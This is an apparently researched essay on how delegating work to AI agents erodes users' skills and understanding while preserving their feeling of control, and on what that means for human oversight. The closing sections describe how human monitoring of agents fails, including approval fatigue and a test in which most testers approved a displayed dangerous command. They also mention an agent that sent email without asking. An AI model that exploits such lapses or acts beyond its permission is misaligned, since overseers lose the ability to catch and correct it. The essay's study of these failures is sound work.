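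The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the detection rate may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several factors, but they could not rule out these explanations.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 endoscopists who used an AI tool. It covered 5,013 examinations from before they had the tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm what the doctor removed.

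| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the tool. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range. The two estimates use different measures and statistical adjustments, so the comparison is rough, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in the Norwegian group.

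Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in study design that might explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients during the months when they did worse without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into examinations without AI, they may have searched less thoroughly rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

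The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors' natural improvement over many months could hide a loss of skill. Both studies measured how well doctors found growths without help, but neither tested whether they knew which growths the AI was likely to miss.

### Watching instead of doing

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch an automated process, which makes them slow to notice and correct its failures. They lose skill because they don't practice, but they can lose awareness within a single session, even if their skills are intact.

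Bainbridge gave several reasons why people monitoring an automated system can miss faults. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large.

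A manual operator also keeps a mental picture of the plant, made up of recent decisions and predictions about what will happen next. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks this picture and must act on very little information.

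In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss of awareness in an experiment where people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to a problem. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to make decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

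The awareness measure comes closest to measuring understanding of the result, since it concerns the state of a particular task at a particular moment. It does not measure how well people understood the expert system's rules. The conclusion about passive processing is inferred from the pattern of results. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* lists reduced vigilance and overconfidence in the system as other possible causes, and describes the mental processes involved as still poorly understood.

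*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* also suggests that a weaker sense of agency may partly explain why delegation weakens understanding. It cites studies in which brain activity associated with monitoring the consequences of an action was weaker when people felt less agency. If feeling less agency causes weaker monitoring, users who no longer feel in charge may pay less attention to what the machine does. But people could also feel less agency because they have stopped following events, or the machine taking over could reduce both agency and attention.

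A common proposal is to automate only part of a task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so improve their awareness. This helps only if the part people still do makes them think about the state of the task. The user of a scheduling agent could click "approve" forty times without learning what is in her week, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers without taking them in.

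An AI agent also changes the problem, because its user often doesn't watch it work at all. She sends a request, does something else and returns to a summary. She struggles because she doesn't know the current state of the work, rather than because her attention lapses. She has to reconstruct from a log what she would have known if she had moved the meetings herself. If a client calls to ask why the meeting is on Friday, she is like an operator who has just walked into the control room and doesn't yet know what has happened.

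### Mistaking a clear answer for understanding

People might make up for these losses if they noticed them. One reason they may not is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to overestimate how detailed one's understanding of how something works is. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They had apparently mistaken being able to use a zip and see its parts move for knowing how it worked.

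Explanations of an AI system's decisions can produce the same illusion about how the system works. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training how much each factor had pushed individual predictions up or down. People used these single cases to form an idea of how the whole system worked, but became less confident in it when the researchers tested their understanding. A user who reads that her agent moved a meeting "because the client was free on Friday" may similarly think she knows how it chooses times, although that reason doesn't explain why the agent rejected Wednesday.

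Fluent answers may lead people to think they understand something when they don't. Getting stuck is usually a sign that a person hasn't understood. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers from an AI remove many of these signals, so people accept answers they would otherwise have checked. Novices are especially prone to this. Barcaui, writing about students who use ChatGPT, connects the problem with *desirable difficulties*, such as recalling a fact from memory or producing an answer oneself, which make studying feel less fluent but improve what people remember later.

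*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) concludes that students may give high ratings to features of an AI tutor that stop them from learning. The argument rests largely on older research into how students judge their own learning. This research gives a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings as evidence of understanding, but the paper doesn't show how often ratings and understanding diverge with a particular tutor.

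Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem before answering. Afterwards, participants estimated that they had solved an average of 16.5 problems correctly, but the actual average was 13.0. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers (77 on a scale of 0 to 100) as in their correct ones (82).

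The AI did improve their results. An earlier sample of 3,543 people solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without help. The comparison was not randomised, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly better than the people using it.

These estimates measure understanding of the result, because people had to judge whether the answers in front of them were right. Fernandes and colleagues also tested understanding of the system in a simple way, by asking how many of the 20 problems the AI would have solved on its own. The average estimate was 17.7, about four more than it actually solved. The spread of the answers shows that some people gave impossible numbers above 20, but subgroups with a normal spread averaged 17.7 and 18.0. The average for the whole sample had been 16.5 before the task, so working through the problems with ChatGPT had not made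 people's estimates more accurate.

If people mostly accepted the AI's answers and thought it would get nearly 18 right, they would expect a high score for themselves, which may explain much of their overconfidence. They received no feedback on whether the answers were correct, so they had little chance to discover the AI's weaknesses.

People who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher on a questionnaire tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21) and the ratings may have reflected general confidence. Without AI, the people who do worst on such tests usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern did not appear in a statistical model of the study's results, because overestimation was common at every level of performance.

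A second experiment with 452 people replicated the findings. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news release about the published research, reports that most people prompted ChatGPT only once per problem, often by copying in the question. People overestimated their scores even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. Daniela Fernandes, one of the researchers, suggests that the AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that they confront their "illusion of knowledge". Rozenblit and Keil's results make this plausible, since trying to explain a device made people less sure that they understood it. But explaining their reasoning might correct people's confidence without teaching them anything, unless they then work out what they had missed.

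The exact numbers apply only to one model and one type of problem. If a newer model solved all 20 problems, an estimate of 17 would be too low. People might then misjudge the results of harder tasks instead, where the model still fails but its answers look just as fluent.

### Explaining what an agent did

A quiz on Trio and a score on logic problems are indirect evidence of how well people understand a task they have delegated to an agent. If the agent rescheduled meetings, for example, researchers could test users' understanding of the result directly by asking them, before they open the log, which meetings it moved and why. To test their understanding of the system, researchers could give them a new request and ask them to predict what the agent will do, including where it will go wrong. Researchers would need to compare the answers with those of people who did the same task themselves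 or with a less autonomous tool.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (October 2026) proposes a study that could include such questions, but it has no results yet. People would answer questions about videos and could ask an AI to find the relevant part, draft an answer or write a short explanation, while remaining responsible for what they submitted. The interface would record what they delegated, and the researchers would compare this record with people's ratings of trust. The record would show how much work someone delegated, but not how well they understood it, since they might delegate the search for a video clip and still be able to explain the clip perfectly.

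The interviews with users of the image editor Atelier address the problem more directly. These users understood editing and could see the result, but they often couldn't see why the system made the choices it did. However, the interviews relied on users' own descriptions of their understanding and didn't test it.

### When delegation does less harm, or helps

In another condition of Bastani and colleagues' experiment with high school students, the AI acted as a tutor that probed what students knew and helped them fill the gaps without giving them the answers. Cash and colleagues report that these students did no worse on the later test than students who had never used AI, though they did no better either. So the harm came from a tool that did students' practice for them, and a different design avoided it.

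*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more encouraging signs in an experiment with maths exercises. After a mistake, students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. They also spent more time on each question where they got help. On a delayed test, the gains were only marginally significant. They appeared mainly on material students had already practised, when the AI was part of exercises that required several correct answers in a row.

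AI help can also make no measurable difference. In *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026), people played an educational game with no AI, with a chatbot, or with an AI that could both chat and act in the game. All three groups understood the concepts better afterwards, and their improvements did not differ significantly. Players never proposed a hypothesis of their own in the 246 queries they sent the AI, so they had little chance to learn by discussing their ideas with it.

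Improved performance is weak evidence of learning, as the Norwegian endoscopists show. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the AI's on-screen marks to train the doctors, so that they would keep finding more polyps after the tool was removed. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool, but there was no clear lasting benefit. The marks showed where to look, but not how to tell a polyp from a harmless fold.

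Delegation could also free people to think about larger questions. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study based on interviews with junior software developers, gives this idea some support. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers no longer needed to ask colleagues about syntax or which library to use, because they could ask AI. They still asked senior colleagues about business rules, project conventions and the overall structure of a program. But the interviews do not show that developers understood these larger questions better, and most developers thought they learned less deeply with AI. A developer who has never struggled with the details of a program may find it harder to judge its overall structure.

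Some of the skills people lose matter little. Calculators and satellite navigation have already taken over work that people once did in their heads. Cash and colleagues expect any damage from AI to fall mainly on the particular skills people hand over. They think basic abilities such as working memory are more resilient, partly because even deliberate training barely changes them. They leave open what might happen if people delegate for decades or start in early childhood.

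Whether a lost skill matters depends on what the person will need it for. Shen and Tamkin tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, which a developer needs to judge AI-written code. The largest loss was in finding errors. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a developer can easily look up the exact syntax. The user of the scheduling agent can safely forget how to compare eight calendars by hand, as long as some tool will always do it for her. She has more to lose if she forgets that a client never takes calls on Fridays, because then a neat and empty week will look right to her.

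## Whether control and understanding trade off

Perceived control and understanding may trade off, because interfaces that make people feel in charge by letting them state goals and make simple choices also hide how the work gets done. A user who tells an AI system to "clear my week" can see at once whether the week is clear. She can feel in charge of her calendar because she set the goal and got the result she wanted, even if she has forgotten her clients' habits. Moving forty meetings by hand might take her all afternoon, but by the end she would know why the budget review is on Thursday.

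The claim that control and understanding trade off is about perceived control. Whether people also give up understanding to gain *actual* control is a separate question with a different answer. The strong version of the claim is that any gain in perceived control reduces understanding, so a single design that improved both would refute it. The weak version is only that interfaces built around goals tend to increase perceived control and reduce understanding.

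Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, describes what users can lose when they no longer work with the steps of a program. People who write their own spreadsheet formulas or short scripts specify both what the computer should do and how. People who ask an AI to write them may specify only what they want, and never learn that the program looks up private data it doesn't need. Mistakes can also be easier to find in the steps than in the result. Someone who reads a formula may notice that it leaves out the last row, which the total alone doesn't show.

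The rival view is that control and understanding support each other. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) describes a cycle in which people plan an action, carry it out and observe what happens. An explanation helps them plan the next action better. Explanations are more useful to "tinkerers", who learn a technology by trying things out, if they can change something and watch the effect. The paper also lists four things that determine how much control a person has: whether relevant actions are available, how closely the outcome depends on them, whether the person can predict the outcome, and whether she can trace its cause. The last two are forms of understanding, so by this definition nobody could have full control of a system she didn't understand.

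Sarkar adds that people who know how a system works have a better idea of what they could ask for. A user who doesn't know that her agent can hold two possible times until a client replies won't ask it to.

Adenuga and Dodge illustrate different amounts of control with a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated cartoon contraption that wipes a diner's chin. When the diner lifts her soup spoon, it pulls a string and sets off a chain of steps that ends with a napkin swinging across her chin. Adenuga and Dodge think a person has most agency when she wipes her own chin, less when she starts the machine with a button, and least when it starts every time she lifts the spoon. The diner can see every part of the machine, but knowing how it works gives her no control beyond when it starts.

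### Reaching the goal without controlling the steps

People could easily feel in control of something they don't understand if the feeling depended mainly on reaching a goal. Kumar and Srinivasan (2014) tested a version of this idea in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*. Sixteen people used a joystick to steer a "wolf" (a yellow circle) towards a "sheep" (a blue disc). Eight numbered but otherwise identical wolves moved around the screen, and participants had to work out which one was theirs. As with Collier and colleagues' robot arm, the direction of the participant's wolf combined the person's command with the computer's, and the joystick's share was 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1.

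Each trial ended when any wolf caught the sheep. Participants then picked the wolf they thought they had controlled, and rated from 0 to 8 how much they identified with it and how much their actions had affected its movement. Kumar and Srinivasan left out the trials in which the joystick had no influence, because participants did not control any wolf in those trials.

The participant's wolf caught the sheep in 22% of trials. When another wolf caught it first, people identified more strongly with their own wolf if the joystick had given them more control. The amount of joystick control made no significant difference when their own wolf caught the sheep. This pattern was only just significant, but it was clearer in a second experiment with 22 people and four wolves.

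The question of whether people's actions had affected the wolf is closer to perceived control, and the answers were less consistent. In the first experiment, ratings rose with joystick control whether or not people caught the sheep. In the second, joystick control made no difference after a catch. Kumar and Srinivasan suspect that the first experiment had too many competing wolves with the same goal.

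In the second experiment, the computer steered one wolf after the sheep and moved two others at random. When the chasing wolf caught the sheep, people who had mistaken it for their own claimed more influence than people who had picked one of the randomly moving wolves, although they had no influence over either kind.

Kumar and Srinivasan's "control of the goal" is really success in achieving it. The experimenters gave everyone the same goal, so the experiments don't show what happens when people choose their own. A user who delegates her scheduling chooses the goal, but she may not know whether the agent has achieved it. The samples were also small, so joystick control may have had some effect after a catch that the experiments didn't detect. Success doesn't always preserve the sense of agency, either. In Coyle and colleagues' pointing task, the cursor reached the target the user wanted,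 but intentional binding still weakened when the computer helped more. Sarkar cites both lines of research to argue that people can have a sense of agency without low-level control, and can lose it while they still control the goal.

These experiments make it plausible that people can feel in control without knowing or controlling the steps. They don't show that people learn less as a result, because nobody tested what participants understood about how the computer steered.

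### Guidance, steering and exposed workings

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 people about both control and learning. They used two AI assistants, one that tried to do the whole task and one that guided them through it. The guided assistant listed the steps, with pictures of the buttons to look for, and offered to do the trivial ones. Users could correct the details it had extracted from their request before it acted. Participants worked in Google Sheets, where one task was to find the five best products and chart their sales by region, and in Figma, a design program that none of them had used.

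Most people felt more in control with the guided assistant, 18 of the 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma. Sixteen also said it did more to help them learn the steps. Their work was much better too:

| | Full automation | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sheets tasks completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of the completed part | 12% | 82% |
| Share of the Figma tasks completed | 20% | 55% |
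| Accuracy of the completed part | 5% | 40% |
| Attempts at trial and error, both programs | 192 | 89 |

Perceived control and reported learning rose together, which counts against the strong version of the trade-off. This result is less informative about the weak version, because the automated assistant often failed. Khurana and colleagues designed it to make some of the mistakes real assistants made, such as colouring a whole spreadsheet instead of the values above 40 in one column. Nobody completed all the tasks in either program with it, and about three-quarters of the trial and error involved undoing its mistakes. One participant said, "I felt helpless and couldn't understand what went wrong." The trade-off should appear when automation works well enough for people to feel in control without trying to learn more, and a more reliable assistant could have had that effect.

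The evidence about understanding is also limited, because it comes mainly from people's own reports that the assistant had helped them learn. However, half of them did apply to a later task what the guided assistant had shown them in Figma. The two assistants differed in several ways, so the pictures, the step-by-step structure or the chance to correct details could each have made the difference.

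Guidance also had drawbacks. Some people found the instructions too detailed for things they already knew how to do, and others couldn't match the pictures to the screen. Six of the 20 preferred full automation, mostly men who worked in computing and wanted to save time. One of them said, "I don't care about how to make shapes in Figma."

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, tested understanding with questions that had right answers. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes, and randomly split them into two equal groups. One group edited the model's training data by hand, choosing which variables to include and setting upper and lower limits for each. The other group reviewed problems that the system had found in the data and chose which automatic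 corrections to apply. Both groups had ten minutes and could consult a dashboard that explained the model. Before and after the task, participants answered questions about which factors drove the model's predictions and how its output would change under different conditions.

Among people who edited by hand, 84% made the model more accurate than it had been at the start, compared with 67% of those who used automatic corrections, though the manual editors needed more clicks. The change in understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. Understanding improved significantly in the manual group (p = .019) but not in the automatic group (p = .093), which doesn't show that manual editing taught people more, because similar gains can fall on either side of the significance threshold. People's ratings of their own understanding rose slightly more with automatic corrections, but that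 difference was not significant either.

So more actual control did not noticeably reduce understanding or clearly increase it. A general trade-off would predict a reduction, and the rival view would predict an increase. People may not have had time to learn much by tinkering in ten minutes, and both groups could learn from the same dashboard. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured trust but not perceived control, so they can't show whether either group felt more in control than its understanding justified.

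A designer could try to avoid the trade-off by keeping the request simple and showing the workings to anyone who wants to see them. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot built this way to choose a laptop. Users described what they wanted, and a separate program ranked the laptops by penalizing each one for failing to match. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opened a chart and a written explanation, and a further click showed the exact penalty for each feature.

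Four of the seven people had trouble with this explanation, which was the most serious problem in the study. One asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" Another wanted to see how well a laptop matched and kept reading higher numbers as better. The program also penalised laptops for not meeting requirements it had only inferred, which confused one person when a laptop lost its place because of its storage. People were still satisfied with the chatbot, and six of the seven said they would use or try one like it, often because it saved effort.

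Seven people are enough to find flaws in a design but too few to estimate how common those flaws are, and Schott and colleagues did not ask questions to test understanding. Still, the case shows that accurate information about how a system works can fail to help people understand it. The users could read the penalties but not change them, and some asked for filters and sorting. A control that let them reduce the importance of storage and watch the ranking change might have explained the penalty better than the number did. The rival view predicts this, but nobody has compared the two designs.

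Understanding what a system will do doesn't give people control over it. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study objected that the agent had sent their email without asking. Yet their ratings of how well they had understood beforehand what the agent would do did not differ significantly between the email task and the other tasks.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

A preview would have given those students the right to stop the email. But people also need to know enough to use such a right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economic theory of who decides in firms, distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, an outside member of a thesis jury has the right to reject a thesis, but if she doesn't look into it until it is finished, she usually has little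 choice but to accept it.

In their model, a principal, such as a manager, employs an agent to investigate several possible projects and recommend one. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a bad mistake. The principal becomes fully informed with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Both can raise their chances by making more effort, which has a cost. The principal can always overrule the agent, and does so if she is informed and prefers another project. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts the recommendation, because she might choose something worse herself. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore makes the effective decision with this probability:

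probability that the agent decides = (1 − E) × e

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent in the rescheduling example has enough information to recommend a time for 90% of meetings, so e = 0.9. At first the user knows enough to choose a time herself for 60% of them, but after a year of delegating, for only 20%.

| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides | 0.60 | 0.20 |
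| The agent decides | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Nobody is informed, so the meeting stays put | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The number of meetings that the agent effectively decides rises from about 14 to about 29 out of forty. The user still sees every proposal and can reject any of them, so many of the cues that make her feel in charge are the same as before. None of these studies tested whether people in this position would feel as in charge as before.

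Losing real authority can be a sensible choice. Aghion and Tirole write the principal's expected benefit as:

benefit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of becoming informed

B is the value to the user of her favourite project, and α, called congruence, is the share of that value she can expect when the agent gets its own favourite. If B = 1 and α = 0.8, the fall in E reduces her benefit, before costs, from 0.888 to 0.776. She is better off if the effort she saves by knowing less about her meetings is worth more than 0.112. If α is only 0.5, meaning the agent's choices suit her less well, the loss is 0.22.

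The illustration assumes that information is all or nothing, whereas a user may know that a client dislikes Fridays but not that he is travelling on Wednesday. It also assumes that the user's chance of being informed about a meeting is independent of the agent's, and that she knows when she is uninformed. A user who overestimates her understanding might approve a bad time because she believes she has checked it, or overrule a good one.

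The example also keeps e at 0.9 when the user's knowledge declines. In the original model e would rise, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when their boss is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole count this extra effort as a benefit of the boss stepping back. An AI agent has no obvious reason to search harder when its user stops paying attention, so the user may lose authority without getting that benefit.

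A human subordinate may also recommend a project that helps his own career. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most current AI agents probably have no hidden agenda of this kind, though they can still act in undesirable ways. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the theory's formal vocabulary applies well to AI agents, but points out that economists developed it for agents who maximise their own utility under a contract. Even if the scheduling agent has no ambitions of its own, α is below 1 when the agent lacks something the user once knew, such as which client never takes calls on Fridays.

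The formula may understate the agent's power in one respect. If the agent offers three possible times and the user makes an informed choice among them, the decision counts as hers under the formula. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI advice in organisations, argues that a system can gain real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, even when managers keep final approval.

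The model supports the rival view about actual control. A user who understands less has less real authority, however many controls she is given. She can lose both and still feel in charge, which is why the trade-off can seem worthwhile to her. The information she needs is about the options and their consequences. The laptop buyers could have memorized every penalty and still not known which laptop would suit them.

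### What it costs to keep both

Control and understanding are most likely to trade off when a user states a goal, the result looks right and nothing prompts her to examine it further. This situation will become more common as agents become more reliable. The trade-off is less likely when she does some of the work herself and can see how the system responds, but then delegation saves her less time and effort.

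Different designs burden the user in different ways. Step-by-step guidance takes time to read, and editing data by hand takes more clicks and lets people introduce their own mistakes. One participant in Bhattacharya and colleagues' study thought it too risky to change medical data directly. Pochampally and colleagues note that previews slow the agent down. They also suggest letting users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent always asks before sending an email but never before searching for a file. But if there are too many settings, people may allow everything or forbid everything.

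A user can also write down what she knows. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that human subordinates learn many of the reasons behind a task through conversation and shared experience, but that an AI agent needs those reasons in an explicit form that its user can inspect later. For example, a note that a client never takes calls on Fridays would improve the agent's choices and remind the user of something she might forget, but she would have to write the note and keep it up to date.

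Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Khurana and colleagues tried out a version of their guided assistant that skipped steps the user had already completed. Ten people used it in Photoshop while a researcher secretly chose which step to show next, and all four of the experienced users among them liked it. The test gathered first reactions and didn't measure how much people learned.

Another option is to let the agent act first and step in only when something is badly wrong, which Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*. The principal doesn't have to approve everything in advance, but reversing a decision causes problems of its own, so she should do it only when the benefit outweighs them. Once the agent has emailed a client, changing the time again means an apology and a second email, so the user may accept a time she would have rejected in a draft.

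Checking everything equally is also wasteful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the value of being informed about a decision, before counting the effort, is:

(1 − e × α) × B

Suppose the agent's choices suit the user perfectly for a routine team meeting (α = 1) but less well for a client call (α = 0.5). If e is 0.9 and both matter equally to her, being informed is worth 0.1 for the team meeting and 0.55 for the client call. She should therefore put most of her effort into client calls and let many team meetings go through unread. But she can do this only if she already knows where the agent's choices tend to go wrong.

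## What perceived control is worth to human oversight

Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person monitors an AI system and can interpret, override or stop it. Someone who decides which of an agent's actions to check is already overseeing it. The main purpose of oversight is to keep the system's mistakes from doing harm, so an overseer's feeling of control is useful only if it helps her prevent that harm.

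### What an overseer needs

The best-known legal standard is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems for law enforcement and border control, but probably not a personal scheduling agent. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what providers must enable overseers to do. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

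These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

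Article 14 does not require overseers to feel in control, and it lists abilities without explaining how they combine. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The table matches these conditions with Article 14, largely following the paper's comparison. The last column is an inference from the research on perceived control.

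| Condition | What the overseer needs | Related duties in Article 14 | What a feeling of control could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does, or its effects | Overriding the output, stopping the system | Nothing |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see a risk and know what would reduce it | Understanding limits, interpreting output, awareness of automation bias | No knowledge; it might encourage or discourage checking |
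| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, including staying attentive | Overriding, stopping, awareness of automation bias | Possibly attention |
| Fitting intentions | A real wish to reduce the risk | Little direct equivalent | Possibly a sense of responsibility |

Sterz and colleagues rule out *pseudo-options*, which only seem to let a person influence the system. A broken stop button is one of their examples, even if it makes people feel in charge.

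A feeling of control more plausibly helps with self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. She has the knowledge and the controls but can't keep her attention on the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, recommends giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy, and suggests that satisfying work could also improve their intentions. If part of the benefit comes from *feeling* autonomous, perceived control would help. But an overseer needs all four conditions, so attention and good intentions cannot replace a working stop button or knowledge of what the agent is doing.

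### Recognising faults and being ready to step in

An overseer can meet all four conditions well enough for her job and still miss some faults. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying these misses with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for them. One is low *sensitivity*, a poor ability to tell faulty actions from sound ones. The other is a high *threshold*, which means she needs a lot of evidence before she steps in. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other AI systems' work, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The threshold is where the overseer draws the line between them.

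Suppose the scheduling agent takes 200 actions in a month and four are faulty. The user reviews half of the actions, chosen at random, and recognises 40% of the faults she reviews:

faults caught = faults × share reviewed × share of reviewed faults recognised

4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

On average she catches fewer than one of the four faults, though she could have felt in control the whole time. Each fault has an 80% chance of getting past her, so she catches none in about 41% of months (0.8⁴).

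To separate sensitivity from the threshold, we also need to know how often she stops sound actions by mistake. Let that be 5% of those she reviews. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of faults stopped) − z(share of sound actions stopped)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For this user, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39. She reviews 100 actions, of which two are faulty on average. The next table shows what happens to them if only her threshold or only her sensitivity changes.

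| | Share of faults recognised | Share of sound actions stopped | Faults caught | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 5% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Readier to step in | 65% | 16% | 1.3 | 16 |
| More reluctant to step in | 18% | 1% | 0.4 | 1 |
| Better at telling faults from sound actions (d′ = 2.5) | 80% | 5% | 1.6 | 5 |

Feeling in control could plausibly make a user either more or less willing to override an AI system. A user who feels that her calendar is hers to run may be readier to reject a doubtful change, but she may also feel that everything is going as she intended and let the change through. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may also stop overriding a system if they have to file a report each time and think they can't justify the decision.

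A feeling of control cannot by itself raise the user's sensitivity to mistakes, because it contains no information about the meetings. To recognise that a Friday call is a mistake, the user has to know the client's habits, or at least which of the agent's changes need checking.

One objection is that people seem to pay more attention to events they feel they control, and attentive people recognise more. A user who reads each change carefully instead of glancing at it might well improve her measured sensitivity, and might also review more than half of the changes. This is a real benefit, but it comes from reading, and her knowledge limits how much reading can help. If she has forgotten the client's habits, she can study the Friday call for ten minutes and still approve it.

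Adding a second person can raise sensitivity. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers may waive this for policing and border control. If a second reviewer as good as our user checked the same actions independently, and either could stop an action, the two would recognise 64% of the faults and stop about 10% of the sound actions. One reviewer could not do as well by changing her threshold. In practice, the gain would be smaller because two people with the same training and the same screen will often miss the same faults.

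### Approving by habit

The best data on how people oversee agents come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default for its user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

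A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. In the scheduling example, 98% of the agent's actions were sound, so a perfect overseer would approve 98% of them. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people are evidently willing to say no to the agent. A plan lets them decide about what they want, which they are well placed to judge, whereas a permission prompt requires them to judge one technical command among dozens. Plans may also need more changes than commands do.

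To test whether people were checking permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

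Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. Anthropic does not say how often the testers rejected safe commands, so the result can't show whether they were reluctant to reject commands or had trouble telling unsafe commands from safe ones.

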